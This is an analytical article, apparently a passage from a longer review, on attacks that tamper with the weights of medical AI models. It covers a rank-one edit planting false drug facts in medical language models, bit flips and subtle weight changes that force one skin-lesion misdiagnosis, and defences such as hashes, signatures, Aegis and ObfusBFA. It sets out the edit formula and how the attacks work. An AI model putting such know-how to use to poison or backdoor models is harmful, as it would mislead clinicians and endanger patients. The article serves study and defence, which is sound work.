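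Some bit flips changed the answers with little effect on accuracy. On Llama-2-7B, at least 14 of the 64 flips chosen by the 2019 search method made the model give the same answer to more than half of the exam questions but reduced its accuracy by less than a tenth.

### False facts in medical language models

In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) changed about 1.1% of language models' weights to alter what the models output about drugs and diseases. Each edit targets a fact, such as what insulin treats, rather than an image or a class of images. In GPT-J, which has six billion weights, 1.1% is about 66 million, almost three times as many as Inception v3 has in total.

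The edit changes a single weight matrix W in one layer. When the model processes the name of a drug, earlier weights turn it into a list of numbers k, called the key. The matrix turns the key into another list, the value v = Wk, which influences how the sentence continues. The attacker first searches for a value v* that makes the false ending most likely, for example "hypoglycemia" (low blood sugar) after "Insulin is a common medication that treats". The new matrix W* then follows from one formula:

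W* − W = (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

If both sides are multiplied by k, the fraction cancels and leaves W*k = v*, so the drug's key now produces the false value. For any other key k′, the output changes by

(v* − Wk) · (C⁻¹k)ᵀk′ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk),

which is close to zero if k′ has little in common with k. The matrix C describes how keys vary and helps keep the edit away from patterns that many of them share. (The paper defines C as kkᵀ, but for a single key that matrix has no inverse, so C presumably combines many keys.) Although millions of weights change, the whole edit consists of two lists of numbers multiplied together.

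Han and colleagues tested the attack with 1,025 false statements on 928 topics. They used GPT-4o, a commercial language model, to write the statements and the test questions, 5,125 prompts in total. A doctor checked 50 entries and found 47 consistent with the intended falsehood, two almost consistent and one inconsistent. The team attacked GPT-J, Llama-2, Llama-3 and Meditron (a medical version of Llama-2), all with fewer than ten billion weights.

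The same team's preprint, *Medical Foundation Models are Susceptible to Targeted Misinformation Attacks* (2023), gives detailed figures for GPT-J on an earlier set of 1,038 statements. The model ranked the false ending above the true one in 2.4% of cases before the edits and 99.7% after. With reworded prompts, the rate rose from 3.9% to 95.0%. The journal version instead measures success by how many of the predicted word pieces match the false ending, so these percentages do not apply to it.

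The skin lesion experiments did not include a comparable test on a second photograph of the same lesion. Such a test is easier to pass with text, because each version of a question can name the same drug and so produce a similar key, while two photographs of a melanoma have no such label in common.

The errors also spread to longer answers. After one edit, GPT-J described nitroprusside, which lowers blood pressure, as a treatment for high blood sugar in several contexts. After another edit, which linked aspirin to cancer treatment, it used words such as "gene" and "chemotherapy" more often. In the preprint, 79.8% of the answers to related questions were closer in meaning to the false statement than the unedited model's answers were. This is a fairly weak test, because answers that varied at random would be closer about half the time.

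GPT-J's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, was 7.82 both before and after the edits. This suggests that the edits did no broad damage to its language ability, but a few new errors about insulin would hardly change an average over general text. Han and colleagues therefore also tested prompts unrelated to the edited fact, and found that their method preserved the answers to these better than ordinary training on the false statements did.

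They warn that a false fact in a public model could reach medical chatbots that others build from it. That depends on whether the edit survives fine-tuning, as the 2018 skin lesion attack did, but their main experiments query the edited models without fine-tuning them first.

Their test closest to medical practice used questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. They wrote 1,048 false statements related to the questions, edited Llama-3 accordingly, and found that its answers differed from the original model's in 36.0% of cases. The share of new errors may be well below 36%, because some of the original answers may already have been wrong and an edit could have corrected a few.

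## Why small weight changes can alter one diagnosis and spare the rest

A classifier's score for a diagnosis depends on a very large number of weights, and an attacker can move the score by changing any of them. If the changes are small, the score z moves by about

Δz ≈ Σ (∂z/∂w) · Δw,

where the sum runs over the altered weights and Δw is the change to weight w. The derivative ∂z/∂w is the score's sensitivity to that weight. This is a first-order approximation, which means that it treats each sensitivity as fixed. The sum can be large even when every term is tiny, as long as there are many terms and most have the same sign.

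### A toy example with 79,000 weights

Suppose an attacker changes 79,000 weights, the higher of the two possible counts for the 2017 preprint's attack, by 0.001 each. Suppose also that the target image's score for "benign" has a sensitivity of 0.1 to each weight, an invented figure. Each change then moves the score by 0.0001. If every change pushes the score up, the total is 79,000 × 0.0001 = 7.9. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical total is √79,000 × 0.0001, or about 0.028.

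A shift of 7.9 would easily reverse a diagnosis. If melanoma starts with a lead of 3 in a two-way classifier, its probability is 95.3%. The coordinated changes put "benign" ahead by 4.9, with a probability of 99.3%, while the random changes leave melanoma at about 95.1%. The total shift from coordinated changes grows in proportion to the number of weights, but the total from random changes grows only with the square root of that number, so the advantage of choosing the directions is larger in models with more weights.

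The example leaves out that real sensitivities differ widely from weight to weight and that the attacker picks weights with high ones. That choice matters because the true count for the 2017 attack may be closer to 8,000. With a sensitivity of 0.1, that many changes would move the score by only 0.8, too little to overturn a lead of 3. Sensitivities also shift as the weights change, so the published attacks recalculate them after each round. The example also leaves out changes in the competing score for melanoma and the developer's later fine-tuning, which changes all the weights again.

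The 7.9 is therefore not an estimate of the shift in the experiment. Zhang and colleagues' altered classifier gave its targets an average benign probability of 0.76, a lead of only about 1.15 for benign. If melanoma had started 3 ahead, the whole shift would have been about 4.2.

### Why other images keep their diagnoses

The same weight changes apply to every patient's image, but the score's sensitivity to them differs from image to image. In the classifier head, the score is a sum of weights times features, so its sensitivity to a weight is the value of the matching feature. If a feature is 2 for one lesion and 0 for another, raising its weight by 0.5 adds 1 to the first lesion's score and nothing to the second's. In earlier layers, the sensitivity depends on the number the weight multiplies and on how strongly later layers respond to the result, and both vary between images.

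Other images can keep their diagnoses even if their sensitivities partly match the target's. In the toy example, suppose another image has sensitivities of the same size, but only 55% have the same sign as the target's. The 79,000 changes then push its score up 43,450 times and down 35,550 times, for a net rise of 0.79. An image where melanoma leads by 3 would keep its diagnosis, while one with a lead of 0.5 would not. At 70% agreement, the net rise would be about 3.2, and even the first image's diagnosis would change. The 2017 and 2018 attacks therefore look for weights that matter to the target but have little effect on other images.

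If this explanation is right, the patients most at risk of an unintended change in diagnosis are those whose images were already borderline or resemble the target. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Ji and colleagues tested this. They report how many diagnoses changed, or how much accuracy fell, but do not describe the affected images.

Both papers also argue that a network able to memorise thousands of images can memorise one exception. They cite research showing that many deep networks can memorise their entire training sets, and the universal approximation theorem, according to which a network with a single hidden layer can represent any continuous function. The alteration bends the boundary between two diagnoses around the target and leaves it almost unchanged elsewhere.

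Ji and colleagues are right to claim only that these results "may partially explain" the attack. The theorem establishes that suitable weights exist for some sufficiently large network, but not that they lie within 0.001 of the weights a hospital already uses. The memorisation results concern training, which can change every weight by a large amount. Capacity makes an exception possible, but the first-order sum better explains why a small change can be enough to create it.

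### Do larger networks make the attack easier?

If spare capacity helps the attacker, the attack should work better on larger networks. Ji and colleagues tested this on their face recognition system, whose full network has about 145 million weights. They made two smaller versions by removing 25% and 50% of the filters (small groups of weights that each detect one pattern) and retraining. With the update scale λ at 0.001, the attack success rate was 28% higher on the full network than on the one with half the filters, and the system's accuracy was 13.3% higher. Success rate and accuracy also rose with network size at the other values of λ they tried.

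The rise in success fits the capacity argument, but other explanations are possible. Removing filters and retraining changes the quality of the features as well as their number, so the attack may have succeeded less often on the smaller networks because they represented faces less well. The test also covers only three sizes of one network. "Half size" refers to the number of filters. When two successive layers each lose half their filters, the second keeps only about a quarter of its weights.

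The rise in accuracy is even weaker evidence. Ji and colleagues treat it as a sign that the attack is harder to notice in a larger network. But a smaller network would probably be less accurate even without an attack, and they do not give the genuine network's accuracy at each size. Concealment depends on the gap between the genuine and altered networks' accuracies, and that gap could have stayed the same while both accuracies rose.

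Zhang and colleagues had earlier measured the side effects more directly. In their system for predicting diagnoses from health records, they varied the length of the list of numbers that represents each medical event from 50 to 200. In all 12 combinations of three classifier types and four diseases, the attack succeeded more often with the longest lists than with the shortest, by 3 to 27 percentage points, and fewer of the other patients' predictions changed. When a small neural network predicted irregular heart rhythm, for example, success rose from 60.6% to 72.7%, and the share of other patients' predictions that changed fell from 1.03% to 0.61%.

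The consistent direction of the differences gives the explanation some support, but the smaller differences mean little by themselves, because the preprint gives two success rates for heart failure, 84.8% and 75.8%, at what appear to be the same default settings. The longer lists may also have helped simply by giving the attacker more numbers to change. If the attacker always altered 20 medical events, which was the default, lists of 200 numbers offered 4,000 numbers to change and lists of 50 offered 1,000. The first-order sum would then have four times as many terms, which would raise the success rate whether or not the model could memorise more. Neither test used skin images.

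### Why simple heads pass the shift on

In the 2018 attack, the attacker moves the target's features towards those of the reference image without knowing which head the developer will use. Ji and colleagues suggest that this works with many heads because most heads are simple. They call a head "pseudo-linear" if a shift in the features produces a proportional shift in the head's output.

If the head has a single layer of scores, those scores change in exact proportion to the features, before the final softmax. Suppose melanoma leads "benign" by 3 for the target image and trails it by 2 for the reference image. As the target's features move in a straight line towards the reference's, melanoma's lead falls steadily from 3 to −2, and the diagnosis changes 60% of the way along. In another developer's head, melanoma might lead by 4 for the target and "benign" by 1 for the reference, so the diagnosis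 would change at 80%. An attacker who moved the features 85% of the way would change both diagnoses to "benign" without having seen either head. A more complicated head might respond unevenly, for instance by giving an unrelated diagnosis to features halfway between the two images.

The experiments with different heads fit this account fairly well. The attack succeeded in 98% of trials with the one-layer head, but in only 80% when the researchers added a convolutional layer. The 99% rate with two layers of scores may add little evidence, because the two layers are mathematically equivalent to one unless a nonlinear function separates them. Ji and colleagues did not measure how linear any of the heads was, so the account remains only a plausible explanation. Fine-tuning also complicates the account, because it changed both the features and the head before the researchers checked the diagnosis.

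Ji and colleagues doubt that it is practical to block the attack with a more complicated head, because such heads need more computation and are hard to train on small datasets. The true relation between features and diagnoses may also be roughly linear, in which case even a complicated head would learn to behave like a simple one.

### What mathematicians have proved

*Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (Yu, Wang and Gao, 2022) proves that, under certain conditions, small changes to a network's weights can make it much less robust while preserving its accuracy. The paper calls the altered weights "adversarial parameters". A network is robust for an image if slight changes to that image do not change its answer. The altered network still classifies an ordinary melanoma photograph correctly, so someone must also alter the photograph to cause an error. The theorems therefore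 concern a different attack from one that makes the network misdiagnose a chosen, unaltered skin image.

Their simplest theorem is about one correctly classified image and a network with a single hidden layer of N units. It assumes that:

- for all images close to this one, the scores of any two classes differ by less than A;
- in every hidden unit, the weights leading to any two classes differ by more than c;
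- at least a share η of the hidden units have an output above b.

Let n be the number of colour values in the image, γ the limit on the change to each weight, and ε the limit on the change to each colour value. If

N > 2A / (min(εγ(n − 1), b) · c · η),

then there are altered weights, all within γ of the originals, with which the network still classifies the image correctly but misclassifies some other image within ε of it.

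Multiplying out gives N · η · c · min(εγ(n − 1), b) > 2A. As in the toy example, many hidden units each contribute a small amount, and their total must exceed the largest possible difference between two scores. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, γ = 0.001, ε = 0.03 and the invented values A = 10, b = 0.1, c = 0.01 and η = 0.5, the layer would need more than 43,000 units.

A second theorem extends the result from one image to a population of images. Under its conditions, the weights can be altered so that at least half of the images have a misclassified neighbour within ε, while accuracy does not fall. The theorem requires a far wider layer, because εγ/m replaces εγ(n − 1) in the width condition, where m is the number of classes. With ten classes and the same example values, the layer would need more than 1.3 billion units. The theorem also makes the mild assumption that the set of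 ordinary images has fewer than n − m dimensions, which is 3,062 in this example.

Yu and colleagues also prove results for deep networks with layers of equal width. Given several assumptions about how strongly each layer affects the scores, altering the weights of a deep enough network can reduce a measure of robustness below any chosen level without reducing accuracy. For a single image, the number of layers that guarantees this grows with 1/γ², where γ is the permitted change, so halving γ roughly quadruples the number. If all the other constants were 1, the network would need about four million layers to guarantee that changes of up to 0.001 could halve the measure. The constants in a real network may make this number much smaller, but the theorem does not give their values.

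Yu and colleagues argue that most networks can meet the conditions of the two single-layer theorems, partly because trained weights behave much like random numbers. But the constant c must be smaller than the smallest difference in any hidden unit, and among random numbers that difference tends to shrink as the number of units grows. Widening the network may therefore raise the required width. The theorems show that small changes can in principle cause hidden damage, but not that a particular medical classifier is large enough to guarantee it.

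In the version published in 2023 under the same title, Yu, Wang and Gao also claim to prove that a second kind of small change exists, in which the attacker alters only a few weights. This attack, too, destroys robustness rather than the correct diagnosis of a chosen image.

Their experiments also compared chosen weight changes with random ones. They used a VGG19 network trained to resist disturbances. It classified 80% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 45% when they disturbed the images to cause errors. Random changes of up to 10% of each weight lowered these figures to 78% and 34%, while chosen changes within the same limit lowered them to 77% and 8%. With a limit of 2%, accuracy on disturbed images was almost the same after random changes (39%) as after chosen ones (38%). An attacker may therefore gain little by choosing the changes if they must be very small, even in a network with millions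 of weights.

Another line of theory about "stealth attacks" comes closer to the medical case. As Yu and colleagues summarise it, the attacker adds a small network U to the original network F, so that the output becomes F + U. The combined network gives a chosen label to one target image outside the developer's validation set and keeps the correct labels for all the images in that set. A single hidden unit could in principle do this. Suppose a measure of similarity to the target is 1 for the target and at most 0.7 for every validation image. A unit that subtracts 0.9 from the similarity, replaces negative results with zero and multiplies by 100 adds 10 to the chosen label's score for the target and nothing for the validation images.

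Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2023), in *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks*, develop a range of stealth attacks and suggest that a disgruntled member of a development team could carry one out. Their theory gives the memorised exception a concrete form, an added unit with a few large weights. This is a different kind of edit from changing thousands of weights by 0.001 each. The theory's guarantee covers only the validation images, so a future patient whose image is similar enough to the target could also receive the wrong diagnosis.

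### Many tiny changes or a few enormous ones

The medical experiments with published success rates differ in almost every respect that might determine how many weights an attacker has to change.

| Experiment | Weights or bits changed | Size of each change | What the attacker needs | Trigger pattern | Success rate | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, skin lesions (2017) | about 8,000 or 79,000 weights | 0.001 or 0.002 | genuine extractor, target image, half of the training data | no | 99.9% at the best setting, though the text implies about 80% | not reported; 3.26% of other diagnoses differed |
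| Zhang and colleagues, health records (2017) | 20 lists of 100 numbers | below 0.004 | genuine extractor, target record, about 22% of the training data | no | over 75% | not reported; under 0.6% of other predictions differed |
| Ji, Zhang and Wang, skin lesions (2017 conference paper) | about a million weights | 0.001 | genuine extractor, target image, part of the training data | no | about 50% after full fine-tuning, about 95% with only the head trained | below 2.06 points |
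| Ji and colleagues, skin lesions (2018) | not reported | not reported; repeated updates with a scale of 0.001 | genuine extractor, target image, one reference image | no | 98% | 0.3 points |
| Latibari and colleagues, skin lesions (2025) | 20 bits in five weights | from about 0.001% of the weight to a factor of more than 10³⁸ | values and memory locations of the weights, access to the image | yes, a white square | 82.5%, without a control | 4.9 points |

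The success rates are not directly comparable. In the first four rows, they are the share of attempts that changed a chosen patient's diagnosis. In the last row, the rate is the share of marked images that received one fixed diagnosis.

Under the first-order formula, changing thousands of weights slightly or a few weights by a lot can shift a score by the same amount. In the toy example, 79,000 changes of 0.001 moved the score by 7.9. A single weight with the same sensitivity of 0.1 would have to change by 79 to have the same effect. Fine-tuning would rarely move a weight that far, but flipping the top exponent bit can move it much further. In the head, the formula is exact however large the change, because each score is a plain sum of weights times features.

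The two methods differ much more in how well they spare other patients. An attacker who makes thousands of tiny changes can choose them so that their effects add up for the target and largely cancel for everyone else. A single enormous change has nothing of similar size to cancel it, so it generally spares only patients whose images have a value of zero for the matching feature. The roughly seven bit flips that Bai and colleagues needed for a chosen ImageNet picture fall between these extremes, because a flip cannot make an 8-bit weight enormous.

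None of the medical experiments establishes the minimum number of weights an attacker must change. Even in the simplified arithmetic, the number varies. Overcoming a lead of 3 with changes of 0.001 takes 30,000 weights if the lead has a sensitivity of 0.1 to each of them, but only 600 if the sensitivity is 5. With changes of 0.01 and a sensitivity of 0.1, it takes 3,000. The number also depends on how far the image is from the boundary, how much later fine-tuning the alteration must survive and how many errors on other patients the attacker will accept.

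## Checks and defences against altered weights

A defender who has a trusted copy of the original weights can detect any change to a model file within seconds. Without one, the defender has to infer the alteration from the model's behaviour, which the 2017 and 2018 attacks on skin cancer classifiers left almost entirely unchanged. Some defences try to make altered weights harmless without detecting them, but these usually reduce accuracy or increase computing time.

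### Comparing the file with a trusted original

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, typically 256 bits long, called its hash. Identical files have identical hashes, and for the functions in common use nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. Changing one weight from 0.5 to 0.50000006 changes about half of the 256 bits, so keeping the edit small does not help the attacker. Comparing the model file's hash with the original's would reveal the 2017 attack whether it altered 8,000 weights or 79,000.

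The developer computes the hash of the downloaded file and compares it with the one the publisher announced. But an attacker who can replace the model on a download page may also be able to replace the hash printed beside it. To address this, the publisher can use a secret key to compute a digital signature from the hash. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it. If the publisher signs a list of the hashes of all the files in a release, one signature covers the weights and any settings and program code. The developer still has to get the public key from a source the attacker does not control.

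A valid signature shows only that the files are the ones the publisher signed. An employee may have altered the weights before the publisher signed them, or the publisher may have unknowingly built the model on someone else's altered extractor.

Ji and colleagues raised two objections to signatures in 2018. The first was that they are inefficient, because many models have hundreds of millions of weights and take up gigabytes. Size is hardly a problem for the classifiers in the skin cancer experiments. At 32 bits per weight, Inception v3 takes up about 95 megabytes, which an ordinary processor can hash in about a second.

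Their second objection was that models change when they move between platforms. Converting 32-bit weights to 16 bits rounds them, which changes the file's hash, so the original signature no longer matches. Ji and colleagues suggest that publishers authenticate a separate version for each platform. A developer can also check the signature on the 32-bit file before converting it. To check a 16-bit file from another source, the developer can convert the trusted original with the same rounding rule and compare the two sets of weights, which should match exactly. If rounding hides an attacker's change to a weight, it also removes that change, because the rounded weight is the same as the genuine one.

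Carelessness may be a bigger obstacle to checking hashes than either objection. Ji and colleagues cite Gu and colleagues' finding that many public models did not match their hashes after download. If mismatches are common and usually harmless, developers will learn to ignore them.

The developer has to check the extractor's hash before fine-tuning the whole network, because fine-tuning changes the weights, and therefore the hash, but often leaves the attack working. After fine-tuning, the developer can sign the classifier to protect it on its way to the clinic.

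### Checking weights in memory

A file check does not detect weights that change in memory after the program has loaded them, as in a Rowhammer attack. *Aegis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes systems that repeat the hash check while the network runs. These systems slow the network down and need a monitoring program that the attacker cannot corrupt. *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025) reports that two runtime defences add 9.1% more computation and 9.7% more time. The first uses additional networks as checkers. The second monitors decoy neurons planted to attract bit flips.

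Rowhammer is slow enough for periodic checks to be useful. Wang and colleagues report that one bit flip takes tens or even hundreds of seconds, so a check every minute might interrupt an attack that needed several flips. It would not reliably catch a single-flip attack before it caused an error.

Hardware can also help protect the weights. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let the machine correct one wrong bit and sometimes two. Target row refresh recharges the memory rows next to heavily used ones before their cells lose too much charge. According to Yan and colleagues, a form of Rowhammer that accesses many rows can bypass both defences. Wang and colleagues note that some small devices lack error-correcting memory.

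The check should also cover program code, because an attacker can disrupt a network by changing only its code, which a hash of the weights would not detect. Yan and colleagues reversed each of the 154,554 conditional jumps (points where a program chooses between two paths) in a mathematical library that neural networks use. Reversing any one of 85 jumps lowered the accuracy of an image classifier, and another 148 caused crashes or timeouts.

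Once a check has found altered weights, the clinic can reload a small classifier from its file. Reloading is slower for language models with billions of weights, so *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) first locates the damage. The method runs the same inputs through the clean and damaged models to find the block of layers where their internal values begin to diverge. It then hashes groups of weights in the affected layer and compares individual weights only in groups whose hashes differ. By the paper's calculation, this takes about 17 million comparisons instead of 1.9 billion for a 16-block model. Replacing the damaged weights restored full accuracy in every case tested.

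### Why an accuracy test is weak

A developer without a trusted original may test the classifier on labelled images instead. In the 2018 experiment, about 648 skin images were available for this, and the genuine classifier was right on 77.2%. The standard error, which measures how much such a result typically varies from one random sample of images to another, is

√(0.772 × 0.228 / 648) ≈ 0.016,

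or about 1.6 percentage points. The attack at its best setting lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, which is two images. For that gap to equal two standard errors, the developer would need about 78,000 labelled images, 24 times as many as the whole experiment used.

Even a test on 78,000 images would not establish whether the extractor had been altered. Fine-tuning varies slightly from run to run, so the developer doesn't know exactly how accurate a classifier built on the genuine extractor would have been. A larger test set also does little to expose the forced misdiagnosis unless it contains the target image.

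Testing the extractor on its original task gives a more precise comparison. If the publisher has reported the accuracy on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the same weights should give almost the same result, with no sampling error because the images are the same. The 2018 attack's gap of 0.1 points on ImageNet corresponds to about 50 images. But the developer would have to prepare the images exactly as the publisher did, since resizing or cropping them differently could easily change that many answers.

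Comparing exact outputs is more sensitive than comparing accuracy. Karamat and colleagues describe LM-Fix, a system for language models that runs a fixed test input through the model and compares the final layer's output with stored values. It misses some bit flips that have little effect, and an attacker who knows the test input may be able to alter the weights without changing the output for that input. It also needs trusted reference values, and a publisher who can supply them can usually supply a hash of the weights.

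### Searching a suspect model for hidden errors

Ordinary malware detection tools are of limited use here. Dynamic taint analysis, for example, tracks which data in a program depend on a chosen source, such as user input. Ji and colleagues point out that in a neural network it might mark everything as dependent on that source, because the calculations mix all the data together.

Scanners for neural networks often look for trigger patterns. For each diagnosis, such a scanner searches for the smallest mark that would make the model give that diagnosis to almost any image. If a few pixels are enough for "benign" while every other diagnosis needs a mark that covers half the image, somebody has probably planted a response to a trigger pattern. The 2017 and 2018 attacks plant no such response, so the smallest mark may be about as large as in the genuine model. Skin classifiers are also harder to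 scan because they often have only two or three diagnoses, which leaves few others to compare a suspicious one with.

Wang and colleagues note that these methods check a stored model for a planted response, whereas bit-flip attacks usually alter a clean model while it is running. A scan before installation would therefore miss such attacks.

Ji and colleagues propose a check that fits single-image attacks better. The developer runs the training images through the extractor and looks for any image whose features differ sharply from those of similar images. Such an image may be close to the target. They did not test the check, and they warn that the training images must represent everything the classifier will be used on. If no training image resembles the target, the check will miss the attack. Even if one does, the attack has moved the target's features towards those of another diagnosis,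 so the result may look like an ordinary mistake. The genuine classifier already made about 148 mistakes on the 648 test images.

Karamat and colleagues also offer a method for defenders who have only the damaged model. It strengthens and weakens each block's contribution by up to 40% and measures how much the model's average error changes. The error changes far more when the adjusted block is the damaged one. The method found the right block in all eight single-flip tests on two Llama language models and raised no false alarm on a clean model. Switching off the damaged block restored much of the lost accuracy. In the smaller model, accuracy rose from 3.2% to 51%, compared with 61% before the damage.

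That is strong evidence for bit flips that ruin a model, but it does not apply to flips that cause an error on one lesion. Such an error hardly changes the model's average error, so the altered layers may react no differently from the rest.

### Adding noise to the weights

A defender who can't find the alteration might still disrupt it by randomly changing all the weights. Ji and colleagues tested this on their altered skin cancer classifier by adding a random number to every weight in the extractor. Each number was between −ε and ε times the average absolute weight.

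| Measure | No noise | ε = 0.1% | ε = 0.5% | ε = 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 98% | 97% | 94% | 88% |
| Misclassification confidence | 0.865 | 0.829 | 0.817 | 0.760 |
| Accuracy gap (points) | 0.3 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 7.5 |

If each rate comes from 100 trials, as in the other tests, the first three could differ by chance. The drop to 88% is probably real, but it comes with a large loss of accuracy. A gap of 7.5 points means about 49 fewer correct diagnoses among 648 images, and the attack still works 88% of the time.

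Adding random noise to the weights is a poor defence because random changes mostly cancel out. In the earlier toy example, random changes of up to 0.001 in all 21.8 million extractor weights would typically move the target's score by only about 0.27, while the attacker's coordinated changes move it by 7.9. The noise also changes every other patient's scores, and many of those patients may be closer to a boundary between diagnoses than the target now is.

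The simulated attacker did not know about the noise. An attacker who expected the noise could push the target's features further towards the wrong diagnosis, so the 88% may be too low in that case.

### Training for bit flips and storing weights in 8 bits

Latibari and colleagues randomly flipped a small share of bits during training to try to make their networks tolerate bit flips. A MobileViT trained this way classified skin lesions with 92.75% accuracy before random flips and 92.24% after. They do not report the accuracy of an ordinarily trained MobileViT after the same flips. Random flips do little harm in many networks, so the training may have contributed little to this result.

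The defensive training raised accuracy after the flips from 10.31% to 24.17% for DeiT, the network worst affected in the original experiment. The training lowered ordinary accuracy by only about 0.3 points, but 24.17% is still too low to be useful for diagnosis. The paper reports no attack success rates with the white square for either network, and the simulated attacker did not adapt to the defence.

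Storing weights as 8-bit whole numbers limits how much a single bit flip can change a weight. The computer stores a whole number q between −128 and 127 and multiplies it by a step size s to get the weight. Flipping the top bit changes q by 128, so if s is 0.001, the weight changes by 0.128. Flipping an exponent bit in a 32-bit floating-point weight can change that weight far more.

After Latibari and colleagues flipped bits in an 8-bit MobileViT, its accuracy was 91.35%, 0.38 points below the undamaged 32-bit version. They do not give the accuracy of the undamaged 8-bit version, so some of the drop may come from converting the model to 8 bits. They also do not report how often the white square still produced the chosen diagnosis.

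Limiting the effect of each flip does not stop an attacker who chooses the flips well. Bai and colleagues needed only about seven flips to change an 8-bit network's answer for one ImageNet picture. Restricting weights further, to −1 or +1, may even help such an attacker. Wang and colleagues' single-image attack, allowed up to 50 flips, succeeded in 98% to 100% of attempts on networks with these binary weights, compared with 52% to 100% on ordinary 8-bit networks. Binary weights do make it much harder to destroy a network's overall accuracy, as their designers intended.

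8-bit storage would not necessarily remove the small weight changes of the 2017 attack either. If the step size s is 0.005, adding 0.001 to a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same, but in about one case in five it moves that value by a full step of 0.005, so the total shift over thousands of weights is about the same as without rounding.

Latibari and colleagues also suggest choosing network designs by the ratio of accuracy after bit flips to accuracy before them. In their results, this ratio is 0.95 for MobileViT and 0.11 for DeiT. They did not search for designs this way, and a ratio from one set of flips per network would be weak evidence for choosing between them.

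### Aegis: answering from a random layer

Many targeted bit-flip attacks change only the classifier head. Aegis, the defence by Wang and colleagues, makes it uncertain whether an image will reach the head. The defender attaches small extra classifiers to the network's intermediate layers. For each image, the program randomly selects three to five classifiers from a pool that includes these and the original head. It uses the answer from the first one whose confidence exceeds a threshold of 80% to 95%. If none does, it uses the last one selected.

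The defender also simulates bit flips in the original network and trains the extra classifiers to answer correctly despite them. The original weights do not change.

Wang and colleagues tested Aegis with two networks on four datasets of everyday images, limiting the attacker to 50 bit flips. They then repeated the tests with an attacker who knew the whole design except its random choices and who also targeted the extra classifiers.

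| Attack | Success, no defence | Success, attacker unaware of Aegis | Success, attacker aware of Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single image, flips in the head (Bai and colleagues) | 52–100% | 0.3–20% | 10–61% |
| Trigger pattern, flips in the head (TBT) | 64–100% | 10–36% | 27–58% |
| Trigger pattern, flips in any layer (ProFlip) | 77–99% | 16–34% | 26–44% |

The last column matters most for a published defence, since attackers can read about it. Against an informed attacker, Aegis still cuts the success rate by roughly half or more in most cases, but successful attacks are not rare. Its weakest results against the single-image attack, 50% and 61%, are on CIFAR-10. The figures are also less precise than they look. For one undefended network on CIFAR-10, the paper reports a 57.6% success rate in one table and 70.2% for the same attack in another.

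Wang and colleagues used Rowhammer to flip ten chosen bits of a network in physical memory, which the 2025 skin lesion experiment did not do. To get several flips into the same memory page, they repeatedly forced the computer to move the page to disk and load it back into a different place, where another bit was vulnerable. Attacks that need several chosen flips in one page are therefore slow but not always impossible. The trigger attack succeeded on 77.8% of images without Aegis and on 2.0% with it, though the attacker did not adapt to Aegis in this test.

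Aegis lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.3 to 2 points. It increased the size of one small network from 1.9 to 6.1 megabytes, but cut average computing time to 46–59% of the original on two small devices because most images exited the network early. Because the exits are random, a medical user may get different diagnoses for the same photograph on different runs, even without an attack.

### ObfusBFA: moving the weights around in memory

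An attacker who wants to flip particular bits has to know where they are. ObfusBFA, by Yan and colleagues, shifts the weights to unpredictable places by inserting parts that do nothing. Some are neurons with all their weights set to zero. Others are whole layers that return their input unchanged. If X is a layer's input, W its weights and φ a function that replaces negative values with zero, an inserted layer L satisfies

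φ(φ(X · W) · L) = φ(X · W).

One defence randomly rearranges the network's weights without changing its answers, so that an attacker's flips land on the wrong bits. The program creates a new arrangement each time it loads the model, and can do so every ten minutes or so in case an attacker works out the current one.

In tests on five networks trained on everyday objects and traffic signs, the single-image attack by Bai and colleagues succeeded in 100% of attempts without the defence and in at most 2.7% with it. The success rate of TBT fell from 77–100% to at most 8.1%, and that of T-BFA, which attacks whole classes, fell from almost 100% to 0.1–21.4%. The defence changed accuracy by no more than 0.02 points and increased the computing time of one small network by 6.6%.

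Yan and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew how ObfusBFA works but not where its insertions were. This attacker flipped every bit within a range of up to 11 positions on either side of each original address. The single-image attack still succeeded in at most 3% of attempts.

This adaptation was weak because one inserted neuron can add hundreds of weights, so the bits the attacker wanted had probably moved much further than 11 positions. For the attack on whole classes, the success rates were identical at every distance tested, which is consistent with the extra flips never hitting anything important. An attacker who could read the new arrangement from memory would be a harder test. Yan and colleagues rely on frequent rearrangement to stop such an attacker, but they did not test whether it does.

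The ObfusBFA paper compares a 1.9% success rate for the single-image attack against ObfusBFA with a 6.3% rate against Aegis on a similar network. These rates are not directly comparable, because the attacker used about 11 bit flips against ObfusBFA and up to 50 against Aegis.

ObfusBFA does not protect against the 2017 and 2018 attacks. In those attacks, the model file already contains the altered weights, and the defence preserves whatever those weights compute, including the wrong diagnosis.

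## What the results mean for using third-party models in clinics

The most reliable way to check a model's weights is to compare them with a trusted original, but a hospital that buys a finished classifier may never have had the original. A technology company may have trained the weights, a public repository may have distributed them, and a device manufacturer may have changed them by fine-tuning. An attacker could alter the weights at any of these stages, and different people could notice the change at each one.

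### From the publisher to the hospital

Google's Derm Foundation is a feature extractor for skin images. According to Google's *Derm Foundation model card*, it turns a 448-by-448-pixel photograph into 6,144 features, which developers can use to train classifiers for conditions such as melanoma. Anyone can download the model from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, immediately after logging in and accepting Google's terms. Google now lists it among its "Legacy Models" but still offers the download.

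Under Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use* (2024), the developer carries nearly all the responsibility. Google supplies the model "as is", without warranty, and may update it. It also forbids any use that could lead a health regulator to treat Google as the manufacturer of a medical device. The documentation for Google's *MedSigLIP*, a newer medical image model under the same terms, describes it as a development tool, not a finished product, and tells developers to independently validate any medical software they build on it. A company that sells a skin classifier built on either model is therefore responsible for weights it did not train.

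| Stage | Who could alter the weights | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | an employee, or an intruder in the training or release systems | the publisher, from its own records |
| Repository | someone who controls the publisher's account or the site's storage, or anyone who uploads a copy | a developer who has a trusted hash or signature |
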